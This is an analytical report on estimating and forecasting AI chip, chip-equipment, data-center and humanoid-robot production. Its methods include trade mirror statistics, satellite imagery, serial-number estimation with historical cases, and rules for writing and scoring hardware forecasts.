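China Economic Review describes its figures as Japanese exports, but they look like Chinese import data. It says the $14.0 billion is 8.5% of the total, which implies a total of about $165 billion. That matches the $164.8 billion of imports from Japan in Chinese customs data compiled by the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, whereas Japan recorded about $126 billion of exports to China. Taken literally, the article's headline means that Japan's chip exports to China soared, but Japan's own records show a small fall that year.

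For chip-making machines, the export and import records differ by only 10%. Some difference is normal because Japan values exports at the port of departure, while import values usually include freight and insurance. Japan also records a shipment when it leaves, so machines shipped in late December can count as exports in one year and imports in the next. The Japanese category, "semicon machinery etc", may also not match code 8486 exactly.

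TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) reports that Chinese customs recorded $14.3 billion of these imports in 2024, almost the same as the $14.4 billion or so implied by Japan's export figures. In 2025, a gap of more than $1 billion opened between the two countries' figures. Freight costs and category definitions can't easily explain this, because they don't change much in a year. More Japanese machines may have reached China through other countries, in which case Japan would record them as exports to those countries, while China would still record them as imports from Japan. An analyst could test this by looking for a matching rise in Japan's exports to likely transit countries.

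Indirect trade is the most likely reason for the much larger gap in integrated circuits. China's $28.7 billion equals 88% of the value of Japan's integrated circuit exports worldwide. Many Japanese chips probably pass through Hong Kong or a packaging plant elsewhere in Asia and gain value on the way. Mirror statistics therefore work much better for heavy machines, which usually go straight to their buyer, than for chips.

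A seasonal rise in imports can also look like a surge. According to TrendForce, China imported $6.4 billion of Japanese chip-making machines in the first half of 2025, which leaves $7.6 billion for the second half, 19% more. But imports also rose by about 17% from the first half of 2024 to the second.

### Transshipment, broad codes and missing quantities

Direct trade between the United States and China now says little about how many American machines China gets. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which relays an analysis of Chinese customs data by Nikkei Asia, gives these imports of chip-making equipment for 2025:

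| Shipped from | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | up more than 17% |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | more than doubled |
| United States | about $2 billion | down more than 34% |

The three largest American toolmakers alone earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce. Some of them have factories in Singapore, so much of this trade is legal production abroad rather than disguised American exports. But all three countries together account for only $11 billion. The rest presumably includes machines from other countries and servicing, which isn't counted in goods trade. Smuggled goods, such as some of Huawei's memory, may not be recorded under the right customs code anywhere.

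Some trade codes are also too broad. Code 8486 covers everything from cheap cleaning equipment to the most advanced lithography machines. China's own longer codes are more useful. According to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, two of them, 8486.20.31 and 8486.20.39, separate out lithography, for which the Netherlands was the largest supplier in 2023 and Japan the second largest. But even these codes wouldn't distinguish an old machine from a new one.

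Import totals can differ by a factor of two depending on which trade codes are counted. TrendForce puts China's imports of chip-making equipment from Japan at a little over $42 billion for 2020–2025, or about $7 billion a year. That is half the recent yearly figures above, so TrendForce's total probably covers fewer codes.

Customs offices often publish value without a useful quantity. Japan, for example, reports its exports of chip-making machines by weight. The weight shipped to China fell 4.5% in 2025 and the value fell 12.2%, so the average value per tonne fell 8% in yen. This may reflect a shift towards simpler machines, though price cuts would have the same effect. Japan does report a unit count for integrated circuits, 28.8 billion, with an average value of about 21 cents each. A million of Nvidia's B200 chips would add only 0.003% to that count but $37 billion to the value, six times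 the total for all 28.8 billion units. Value is therefore a much better measure than unit count for detecting AI chip shipments.

Trade data are most useful as an early warning. Statistics Netherlands' *Exports to Taiwan up, exports to US and China down* reports that Dutch exports to Taiwan rose by over €2.6 billion in 2025, mainly because of chip-making machines, while exports to China fell by €1.6 billion. The machines sent to Taiwan should start to raise its chip output within a year or so. For robots, the closest equivalent is metalworking machinery, which is needed to grind their gears. Japan's exports of it to China rose 13.8% in 2025, but its exports to Asia as a whole rose 13.4%, so the increase doesn't point to anything specific to China. Even a sharp rise could reflect stockpiling ahead of export controls, which China has done with memory chips.

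### Data centers from above

Customs data can show that chips or machines have entered a country, but not whether anyone has switched them on. For AI chips, satellite images can provide much of this missing information. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kW, around ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. All of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that this makes large sites hard to hide.

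The procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the site from news, company statements or permits. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish it from a warehouse.
2. Date the construction. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and put the roof on.
3. Buy a sharper image, with pixels of 30 cm or less, and count the cooling units and their fans.
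4. Estimate the heat each unit can remove from the size and number of its fans, and convert the total to the power of the computing equipment (IT power).
5. Divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

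One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or 211.7 MW by an industry rule of thumb. The two estimates agree to within 1%.

Suppose the same building were full of Nvidia's B300 chips, each rated at 1,400 watts and 2.5 H100e. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for the other equipment:

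210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of IT power

191 MW ÷ (1,400 W × 1.74) ≈ 79,000 chips, or 196,000 H100e

Epoch AI finds that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Applying that factor here gives a range of 140,000 to 275,000 H100e. This range doesn't include the risk of guessing the wrong chip. If the building held H100s instead, it would have about 157,000 H100e.

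The type of chip matters more over time. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the whole site had 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e in September 2026, or 840 H100e per megawatt. That ratio is projected to reach 2,290 in the third quarter of 2028. An analyst who still used the old ratio then would, even with a perfect count of the cooling fans, underestimate the site's computing power by nearly two-thirds.

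Permits give details that images can't. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists how many there are and the power of each. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that permits for sites with their own gas plants often name the turbine model. But a permit describes a plan, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. A government in a hurry could also waive permits, leaving no applications to check.

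Using several sources reduces the chance of a large mistake. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147. At Fairwater, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which it rejected as impossible for a building that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so other analysts may struggle to repeat such work.

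Adding up sites gives a much weaker estimate of the world total. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the true total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. Epoch AI calculated this share by comparing the sites with its count of chip sales, so the satellite data are not an independent check on that count.

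### Power use

Cooling equipment shows only how much computing a site could run. Builders may install the fans months before the chips arrive, and a state could put fans on an empty hall to look stronger. Thermal video from a drone can help show whether a building is operating, but drones are of little use over a hostile country.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reliably reveal a build-out. All the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 would need only about 1% of American generating capacity, and a heat wave or a few new aluminum smelters could hide that demand. Local evidence is better, because a substation and power lines sized for several hundred megawatts, next to a building with few workers' cars outside, are hard to explain unless the building is a data center.

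Small sites could escape notice. Epoch AI says many data centers under 100 MW may be missing from its database, and Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside. A state could spread its chips over hundreds of such buildings, but the connections between them would be slower. That would hinder training a large model more than running many copies of one.

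### Why chip and robot plants are harder to read

Satellite images can show when a chip plant was built, but not the machines and yields its output depends on. A chipmaker can switch a line to a newer process without changing the outside of the building. A plant where 40% of dies are good also looks the same as one where 80% are, and uses about as much power.

Robot plants are harder to check from outside, because assembly needs little power and no special cooling. Agility's RoboFab would look much the same from above at its target output as it does now. Drone footage of Tesla's plant in Texas has been good evidence of when the steel frame went up, but it can't show how many robots the plant will make. Parts deliveries and the number of trucks leaving might give a rough estimate, if analysts could distinguish robots from other boxed goods.

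### Estimating output from serial numbers

Outsiders who can get hold of the products may be able to estimate how many exist from the serial numbers. Suppose a maker numbers its robots from 1 to N, and an analyst sees k of them at random, the highest of which is numbered m. The analyst can then estimate N from k and m.

The k numbers split the N − k unseen numbers into k + 1 gaps, including one below the lowest number and one above the highest. In a random sample, every gap has the same expected size. The k gaps below m contain m − k unseen numbers, so their average size is:

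(m − k) ÷ k = m/k − 1

The best guess for the gap above m is one more gap of that size, so:

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

For example, suppose five robots have the serial numbers 310, 1,140, 2,275, 3,020 and 4,150. The estimated total is 4,150 + 830 − 1 = 4,979. The true total can't be less than 4,150. If it were more than about 7,600, there would be less than a 5% chance of all five numbers being 4,150 or lower. With 20 robots and the same highest number, that upper limit would fall to about 4,800.

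This gives the total number of robots ever made. To calculate yearly output, the analyst also needs either a second sample taken later or the robots' manufacture dates.

### German tanks

American and British analysts in London began developing serial-number analysis in early 1943 because their other sources were unreliable. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recall that reports from agents and prisoners were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for any rate of output at any plant, so analysts chose whatever figure seemed reasonable to them.

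The analysts began with about 2,000 tires from German aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps captured in North Africa. Each tire had a serial number and two letters for its date. Some of the codes were easy to break. Phoenix, for example, used the 12 letters of "Fonix Hamburg" for the 12 months. The analysts worked out monthly output for the five largest makers from about 0.3% of all German tires. They also used mold numbers on the tires to work out how many molds each factory had, and therefore its capacity.

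Tank production was harder to estimate because German officials had given each manufacturer separate bands of chassis numbers and left many numbers unused. A new model always started in a new block of 100. The analysts gathered about 1,200 chassis numbers from log books, repair records and captured vehicles. If they had applied the simple formula to the whole series, they would have counted the unused numbers as tanks, so they first had to find the gaps.

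After the war Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates of monthly tank output with German records:

| Month | Actual output | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for the first month and within 10% for the other two. Conventional intelligence estimates were 4.5 to 8 times the actual figures. Analysts later used mold marks on the wheels of only two tanks to estimate that 270 tanks were produced in February 1944, and German records showed 276.

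### Robots and chips

Estimating production from serial numbers could work for robots today, because companies sell them abroad and buyers post photographs of them, rent them out and resell them. Twenty or thirty serial numbers for one model would be a useful check on a company's announcement that it had built its 10,000th. The sample would have to include robots from different batches and buyers. If a maker exported only its early production, the serial numbers seen abroad would lead to an underestimate of its total output.

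But a maker can easily defeat the method by giving each robot a random number and keeping a private list. German tire makers used date codes to hide a tire's age from customers, with no thought of enemy analysts. A government that knew about the estimates of German tank production would change the numbering at the start of an emergency, though it couldn't renumber the robots already sold. The markings on motors and gears would be harder to disguise, because these parts come from many suppliers that each use their own.

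AI chips are a much less promising target because most are kept in guarded buildings, and the codes printed on them typically identify a production batch rather than a position in a single running count. Dismantling a few chips can still help with narrower questions. For example, the date on the memory in a Huawei chip could help show whether that memory came from the stockpile or was smuggled in later.

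### The missile gap

Analysts in peacetime have made errors as large as those over German tanks. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have about 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

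The estimate described what Soviet industry could produce if the government gave missiles priority. The Soviet government had decided to build only a few of its first model, which was large and clumsy to launch, and wait for a better one. American U-2 spy planes found no large force, but they had photographed only part of the country, so those who believed in a missile gap could argue that the missiles were elsewhere.

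Corona satellites, which returned their first film in August 1960, covered far more ground. The early missiles needed big launch sites with rail connections, which were easy to recognize. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number was probably about four.

Someone forecasting robots could make the same mistake by assuming that China's car industry will build as many robots as it could. The U-2 flights also show why an analyst should record how much of a country has been searched. Finding no secret data centers is much stronger evidence that none exist if the images cover 95% of the likely sites than if they cover 30%.

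### Ranking the sources

The order below is for a government that is trying to mislead outsiders. In ordinary times, company accounts would come first for chips.

| Source | Delay | Precision | Ease of falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner countries' exports of machines | 1–3 months | About 10% by value for direct trade | Hard to falsify, easier to avoid through third countries |
| Satellite images of data centers | Days to weeks | Within 1.4-fold for a site's power, less for its chips | Hard for large sites |
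| Foreign suppliers' accounts | 1–4 months | About 15% for chips when disclosure is good | Hard |
| Serial numbers | Months, until enough products turn up | 10–20% with a good sample | Easy for new products, impossible for those already sold |
| Permits | Often available before construction | Good for plans, poor for dates | Fairly hard to falsify, easy to withhold |
| Satellite images of chip and robot plants | Days to weeks | Good for construction dates, very poor for output | Hard for the building, easy for what is inside |
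| Industry counts | 1–3 months | About twofold for humanoids | Easy |
| The government's own output figures | Weeks | Unknown | Very easy |

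## Writing and scoring forecasts of hardware production

Published counts can settle a forecast only if the forecaster has said in advance which count will decide it. Public statements about robots rarely specify one. In early December 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a useful Optimus robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, but he gave no number of robots (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). If Tesla builds 20,000 that quarter, both its supporters and its critics could say they were right.

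### What a forecast has to fix

A forecast that someone else can check needs six things:

- The product, including which borderline types count.
- The quantity, which could be capacity, output, shipments or installed stock, and whether it is a yearly total or an annualized rate.
- The source, by name.
- The dates of the period, and the day by which the source must have published.
- A range with a stated probability, such as 80%.
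- A rule for what happens if the source revises its figure, disagrees with others or stops publishing.

Take the claim that "the world will soon make a million robots a year". It is already true if robot vacuum cleaners count. If planned capacity counts, Tesla could say that it will get there alone. Here is a version that someone could settle:

> How many humanoid robots will makers worldwide ship in calendar year 2028, according to the first full-year figure that Counterpoint Research publishes? The total includes any robot that Counterpoint classes as a humanoid, including those on wheels. If Counterpoint gives only a minimum, such as "more than 900,000", the minimum is the answer. Later revisions don't change the answer. If Counterpoint has published no full-year figure by June 30, 2029, the answer is IDC's first full-year figure. If IDC hasn't published one by then either, the question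 is void.

Denain and Rivière's trend without an emergency implies about 330,000 humanoids in 2028. A forecaster who trusts that trend to within a factor of slightly more than two might give an 80% range of 150,000 to 750,000. That leaves a 10% chance of more than 750,000, so the chance of a million or more should be lower, perhaps 4% or 5%.

Naming the source in advance matters a lot here, because published counts for the first half of 2026 differ about twofold. A forecaster who could choose among them afterwards could usually find one that matched the forecast.

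It also helps to use a definition that some published count follows. A prediction-market question, *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*, counts only robots that walk on two legs, have hands that can grip, run for an hour without external power, stand at least 1.25 meters tall, and can carry a 5 kg box for 10 meters. This definition is clear and excludes toys, but the research firms don't sort their counts this way, so someone would have to check the robots model by model.

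Forecasts about state urgency depend on an event that may never happen, so they also need a clause that defines the event and voids the forecast if it doesn't occur. The event could be, for example, a presidential finding under the Defense Production Act that names robots.

### Scoring a range

The interval score penalizes ranges that miss the result and ranges that are too wide to be useful. For hardware it works best on a logarithmic scale, with one unit equal to one doubling. On an ordinary scale, if the result is 50,000, a forecast of 100,000 has twice the error of a forecast of 25,000, although each is wrong by a factor of two.

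For an 80% range from L to U, and a result x, the score is:

log₂(U ÷ L), plus 10 × log₂(L ÷ x) if x is below L, or 10 × log₂(x ÷ U) if x is above U

Lower is better. The 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the chance that the range leaves outside. Suppose three people forecast one year's humanoid shipments:

| 80% range | Score if the result is 35,000 | Score if the result is 55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000–40,000 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
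| 20,000–80,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5,000–200,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The narrow range scores best if the result is 35,000, but if the result is 55,000, it scores as badly as a range that spans a factor of 40.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score, where lower is better, by giving a range they don't believe. Raising the top of an 80% range by a tenth of a doubling always adds 0.1 to the score, but also lowers it by 1.0 if the result is above the new top. Raising the top therefore helps only while the chance of a higher result is more than 10%, and an 80% range should leave a 10% chance of a result above its top.

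One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and ten scores may not be much better if they are all for forecasts about robots. A single surge in demand could push production of humanoids, quadrupeds, gears and motors above the forecast ranges together.

### AI 2027's compute and robots

The compute forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 estimated the world's AI computing power at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and predicted 100 million by December 2027. Growth of about 2.25 times a year implies roughly 18 million at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026.

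Epoch AI's count of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the rough estimate of 45 to 53 million for the end of 2026 are both slightly above that path. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the total will pass 100 million before the end of that year. But probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, so the same forecast looks slightly too low for chips sold and slightly too high for chips in use.

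AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reached a similar verdict. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measured quantity moved compared with the scenario, and finds that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure weights each category equally, and weighting each prediction equally instead raises the average to 75%. Compute, the subject of seven of the 15 graded predictions, was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run.

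One of the grades also shows why a forecaster should publish numbers and not just a graph. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, AI Futures Project calculates a pace of 1.04 against a central run of its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 against the line on its published graph, which contained an error.

The grading doesn't cover robots. In AI 2027, the big robot build-up comes in 2028, after superintelligence, so robot counts from 2025 and 2026 can't confirm or refute it. If superintelligence arrives later than in the scenario, a low robot count in 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence arrives, but almost none about how fast it could build factories.

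### Analysts' forecasts for 2026

Most bank analysts expected far too few humanoids. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of shipments for China from 14,000 to 28,000 in January, then to 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). UBS expected 30,000 worldwide, or 35,000 if the technology improved quickly, according to LongPort, a brokerage's news service.

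Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The nine-month total already exceeds UBS's higher figure. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. IDC puts Chinese makers' share of shipments at about 95%, which would be roughly 51,000 of that total.

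| Forecast for 2026 | When made | Figure | Likely result | Error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China | first forecast | 14,000 | 51,000 | 1.9 too low |
| Morgan Stanley, China | January | 28,000 | 51,000 | 0.9 too low |
| UBS, world | early 2026 | 30,000 | 54,000 | 0.8 too low |
| Morgan Stanley, China | June | 50,000 | 51,000 | about right |
| Counterpoint, world | August | over 50,000 | 54,000 | about right |

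The two good forecasts deserve less credit because they came when the year was about half over or later. TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026), from April, also looks much too low, because Counterpoint's nine-month count is already about 2.4 times the 2025 total implied by Counterpoint's own growth rate.

Even the June forecast is hard to score, because "China" could mean Chinese makers or Chinese buyers, and Chinese buyers account for only 78% of IDC's count. If it means buyers, the likely result is about 42,000, which would make Morgan Stanley's January forecast much too low and its June forecast somewhat too high. The bank also excludes prototypes and robots that makers use themselves, which other counts may include.

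Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for humanoid shipments in 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow only 1.7-fold a year to reach the new figure. Denain and Rivière's trend, which assumes no emergency, implies about 2 million humanoids in 2030. The two paths already differ clearly in 2027, with about 86,000 humanoids on Morgan Stanley's and about 130,000 on Denain and Rivière's.

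A high count doesn't show whether humanoids are useful in factories. Eastmoney reports that most of the latest growth came from robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places. UBS analyst Phyllis Wang prefers to watch whether industrial customers who bought early robots order more, according to Yicai's *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*.

### Tesla's targets and TSMC's

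According to LongPort, Tesla planned in early 2026 to have a line with capacity for a million Optimus robots a year operating by the end of 2026. On October 21, Tesla announced that it had started production in Fremont on a first line designed to make a million a year. The plan may count as a success under strict scoring.

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September. At 400 a week, that is about 21,000 a year, or 2% of the line's design capacity. The hands were breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up. Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

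Musk told investors in October that reaching 20,000 Optimus robots a week would take at least another year, according to 虎嗅网. Going from 400 a week to 20,000 in exactly a year would require doubling output about every two months. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the scarcest one to limit the rate of production. Customer deliveries are now due in late 2027, and the remaining problems are hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

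Tesla intends to keep its first 10,000 to 20,000 robots for practice that produces training data. A forecast question that counts robots built would include them, but Morgan Stanley's measure of outside sales would exclude them.

Forecasters can be too skeptical of Tesla as well. *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, is about whether the company will have made 1,000 humanoids of an identical model before 2028. In June 2025 the community put the chance at 10%. At several hundred a week, Tesla would make 1,000 of one model in a few weeks. A common score for yes-or-no questions is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1. If the answer is yes, a 10% forecast would score 0.81, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The answer may still be no, because to count, the robots must perform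 tasks without direct human control.

TSMC, by contrast, set its packaging target too low, and now expects to end 2026 about a quarter of a doubling above it. TSMC was adding lines for a process that already worked and customers who were already waiting, whereas Tesla still has to design a durable robot hand. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but it seems sensible to trust an expansion target more when the company already makes the product in volume.

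UBTech's 2026 target for its Walker S robots will soon provide another test. The company raised the target from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year, so to reach it, UBTech would need to ship more than 4,000 in the second half.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) looked for the same kind of pattern in 18 months of predictions about AI itself. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

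The forecasts Todd discusses mostly cover benchmarks, mathematics, revenue and the use of AI at work, not how many chips or robots factories will make. The revenue forecasts are indirectly relevant to hardware because revenue pays for chips. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

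Todd also explains two mistakes that a hardware forecaster could easily repeat. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speedup would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also gave too little weight to growth from a low base, where a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Bank analysts may have made a similar mistake with humanoids, though their published figures don't show how the analysts reached them.

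Raising every hardware forecast to correct for all this would be a mistake. Software forecasts were too low partly because AI developers could release a better model to everyone at once, whereas a robot maker that finds a better design still has to wait for gears before it can build the robots.

### The questions Epoch AI opened with Metaculus

Denain and Rivière's study came with a series of forecasting questions on Metaculus, which Metaculus lists as having ten. Eight robotics questions that appeared beside the announcement of the series were still open on December 5, 2026, with these estimates on Metaculus:

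| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A state or organization launches a $500 billion project to scale robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 |
| A state's forces deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031 | 50% | 85 |
| Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031 | 25% | 53 |
| Chinese makers' share of high-precision reducer shipments by the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |
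| Most drone deliveries in any year before 2031 | 500 million | 12 |
| Robotics companies that reach a $100 billion valuation before 2032 | 4.5 | 15 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| Criteria met for wide use of robots in American homes before 2033 | 3.8 | 18 |

None of the eight covers how many humanoids makers will produce, so they don't directly test the study's main forecast. Most also have few forecasters. The estimate for drone deliveries matches the number Amazon says it expects to make on its own each year by the end of the decade, and a company's target is a weak basis for a forecast.

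Ukraine deployed about 15,000 ground vehicles in 2025 and expected to deploy 30,000 in 2026. Going from 30,000 to a million by 2030 would take 2.4-fold annual growth, somewhat faster than the current doubling, so 25% doesn't seem unreasonable for the ground-vehicle question. The chance for quadrupeds in war was 40% in late June, according to an earlier copy of Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000*, and has risen since.

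The $500 billion question comes closest to measuring state urgency. But a government could announce such a project and then spend little of the money, so a forecaster would also want evidence from suppliers.

### Early signs after a declaration

If a state declares an emergency, the evidence should arrive in roughly the order below. The times are rough judgments for robots, based on Denain and Rivière's build times and on the order of events in 1940 and 1941, when machine tools ran short well before tanks appeared in large numbers.

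| Sign | Months after the declaration | What its absence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for machine tools and other equipment | 1–6 | No money has followed, or existing plants have idle machines |
| Permits and cleared land | 2–9 | The state is converting old plants, or has waived or hidden the permits |
| Hiring | 4–12 | The buildings have no production lines yet, or workers are moving over from car plants |
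| Higher component prices | 6–12 | The program is small, suppliers have spare capacity, or the state controls prices |
| Output | 6–12 in China or converted American plants, 24 or more in new Western ones | Parts are short, the design doesn't work, or the state is hiding production |

Equipment orders are the most useful of these because a large expansion soon requires them. If none appear in six months, output could still rise for a while as makers fill idle capacity or take gears from other industries, but growth over the following two years should stay close to existing plans. This applies even more strongly to chips because EUV machines take so long to arrive. An outsider should check for orders with domestic toolmakers as well as imports before concluding that China has ordered nothing.

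Missing permits are much weaker evidence, because a Chinese or American program that reused car plants might need few new ones. Satellite images of cleared ground would be a better check. Job advertisements for production engineers and gear grinders would be more informative than those for assembly workers, whom a plant can train while builders finish the site.

Prices are the sign most likely to appear out of order. Buyers who expect a shortage may stockpile within days, as Chinese companies did with memory before export controls. Prices can also stay flat despite strong demand if costs are falling, as Laifual's did while its gear shipments doubled.

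If equipment, workers and parts all arrive but no robots come out, the problem is probably technical. If reported output rises without these earlier signs, the count is suspect, because the maker may be drawing down inventory or counting simpler machines.

A forecaster can put numbers on what an absence means. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a declaration is serious. They expect to see a jump in equipment orders within six months with a probability of 90% if it is serious and 20% if it isn't. If no jump appears:

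0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

The absence of orders cuts the chance that a serious program exists from 50% to 11%. If secrecy means that outsiders would notice such a program's orders only half the time, the chance falls to just 38%. The forecaster should write down these probabilities before looking at the orders, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a secret program would have left no trace.
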